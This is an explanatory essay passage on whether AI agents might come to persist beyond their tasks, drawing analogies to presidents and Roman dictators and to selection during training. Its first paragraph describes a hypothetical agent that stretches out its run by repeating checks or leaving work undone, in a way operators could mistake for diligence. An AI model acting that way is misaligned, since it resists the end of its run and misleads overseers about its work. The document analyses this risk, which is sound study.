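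An agent could plausibly delay the end of its run only where its own work determines when the run ends. An agent that wants to keep running could repeat its checks or leave a small part of the job undone. An operator might find this hard to tell apart from care, because good agents also check their work. Adding a fixed time limit would cap the delay, as the six-month limit did for a Roman dictator.

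### Selection for ambition

People seldom become president without wanting power. Most spend years seeking lower offices, and many who want power less drop out along the way. If one politician in ten is intensely ambitious, and such people are nine times as likely as the others to reach the top, half of all presidents will be intensely ambitious. Presidents are also human, and evolution has given humans strong feelings about survival, status and their children's future. A language model has gone through neither human evolution nor political selection, so the record of presidents may be weak evidence about what goals a trained model would have.

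This objection concerns motive, so it doesn't weaken every part of the comparison. A limit is fragile if those it restrains also control whoever enforces it, whether they want more time for glory, as a president might, or for a task, as an agent might.

Training is also a form of selection, though. It strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and developers discard models that do badly. *Non-myopia stories* notes that engineers add another round of selection when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best, which can favour models that look beyond the episode. According to the post, this effect may not be strong enough to matter, because engineers compare relatively few candidates.

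The number of selection rounds matters a great deal. Suppose one candidate model in 100 has a tendency to persist beyond its episode, and in each round such models are 5 percent more likely to be kept. After 10 rounds, they make up less than 2 percent of the candidates. After 100 rounds, they make up 57 percent. A tendency with even a small advantage can spread, but only if selection continues for long enough and the tendency improves the score.

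Models may also acquire human motives indirectly, by learning from what people write. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of asking a model how Elon Musk would run a business. A model that imitated him well enough might plan as far ahead as he does. The motives that evolution gave people could then influence a model's behaviour, although writing like an ambitious person is different from having that person's aims.

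Some specialists doubt the comparison. In mid-2026, one safety researcher argued that developers were training models on tasks of a week at most, so models would more naturally learn to seek short-term reward than to form the long-range ambitions that make power attractive. A reader of *Non-myopia stories* questioned whether training produces planners, suggesting that an agent rewarded for collecting stamps might just repeat habits that had led to stamps before. Another reader replied that an agent able to plan ahead would outperform one relying on habit, so training should favour planning when the task requires it. Neither reader had evidence from the long-running agents that companies now sell.

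Developers do train some models for persistence. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained from the start to work across several context windows, so its training included continuing jobs past the point where earlier models would have had to stop. Training for this kind of persistence is much narrower than selecting politicians for ambition. A conscientious official can work late without wanting to be president, and a model can likewise learn to keep working on a user's job without learning to want anything for itself.
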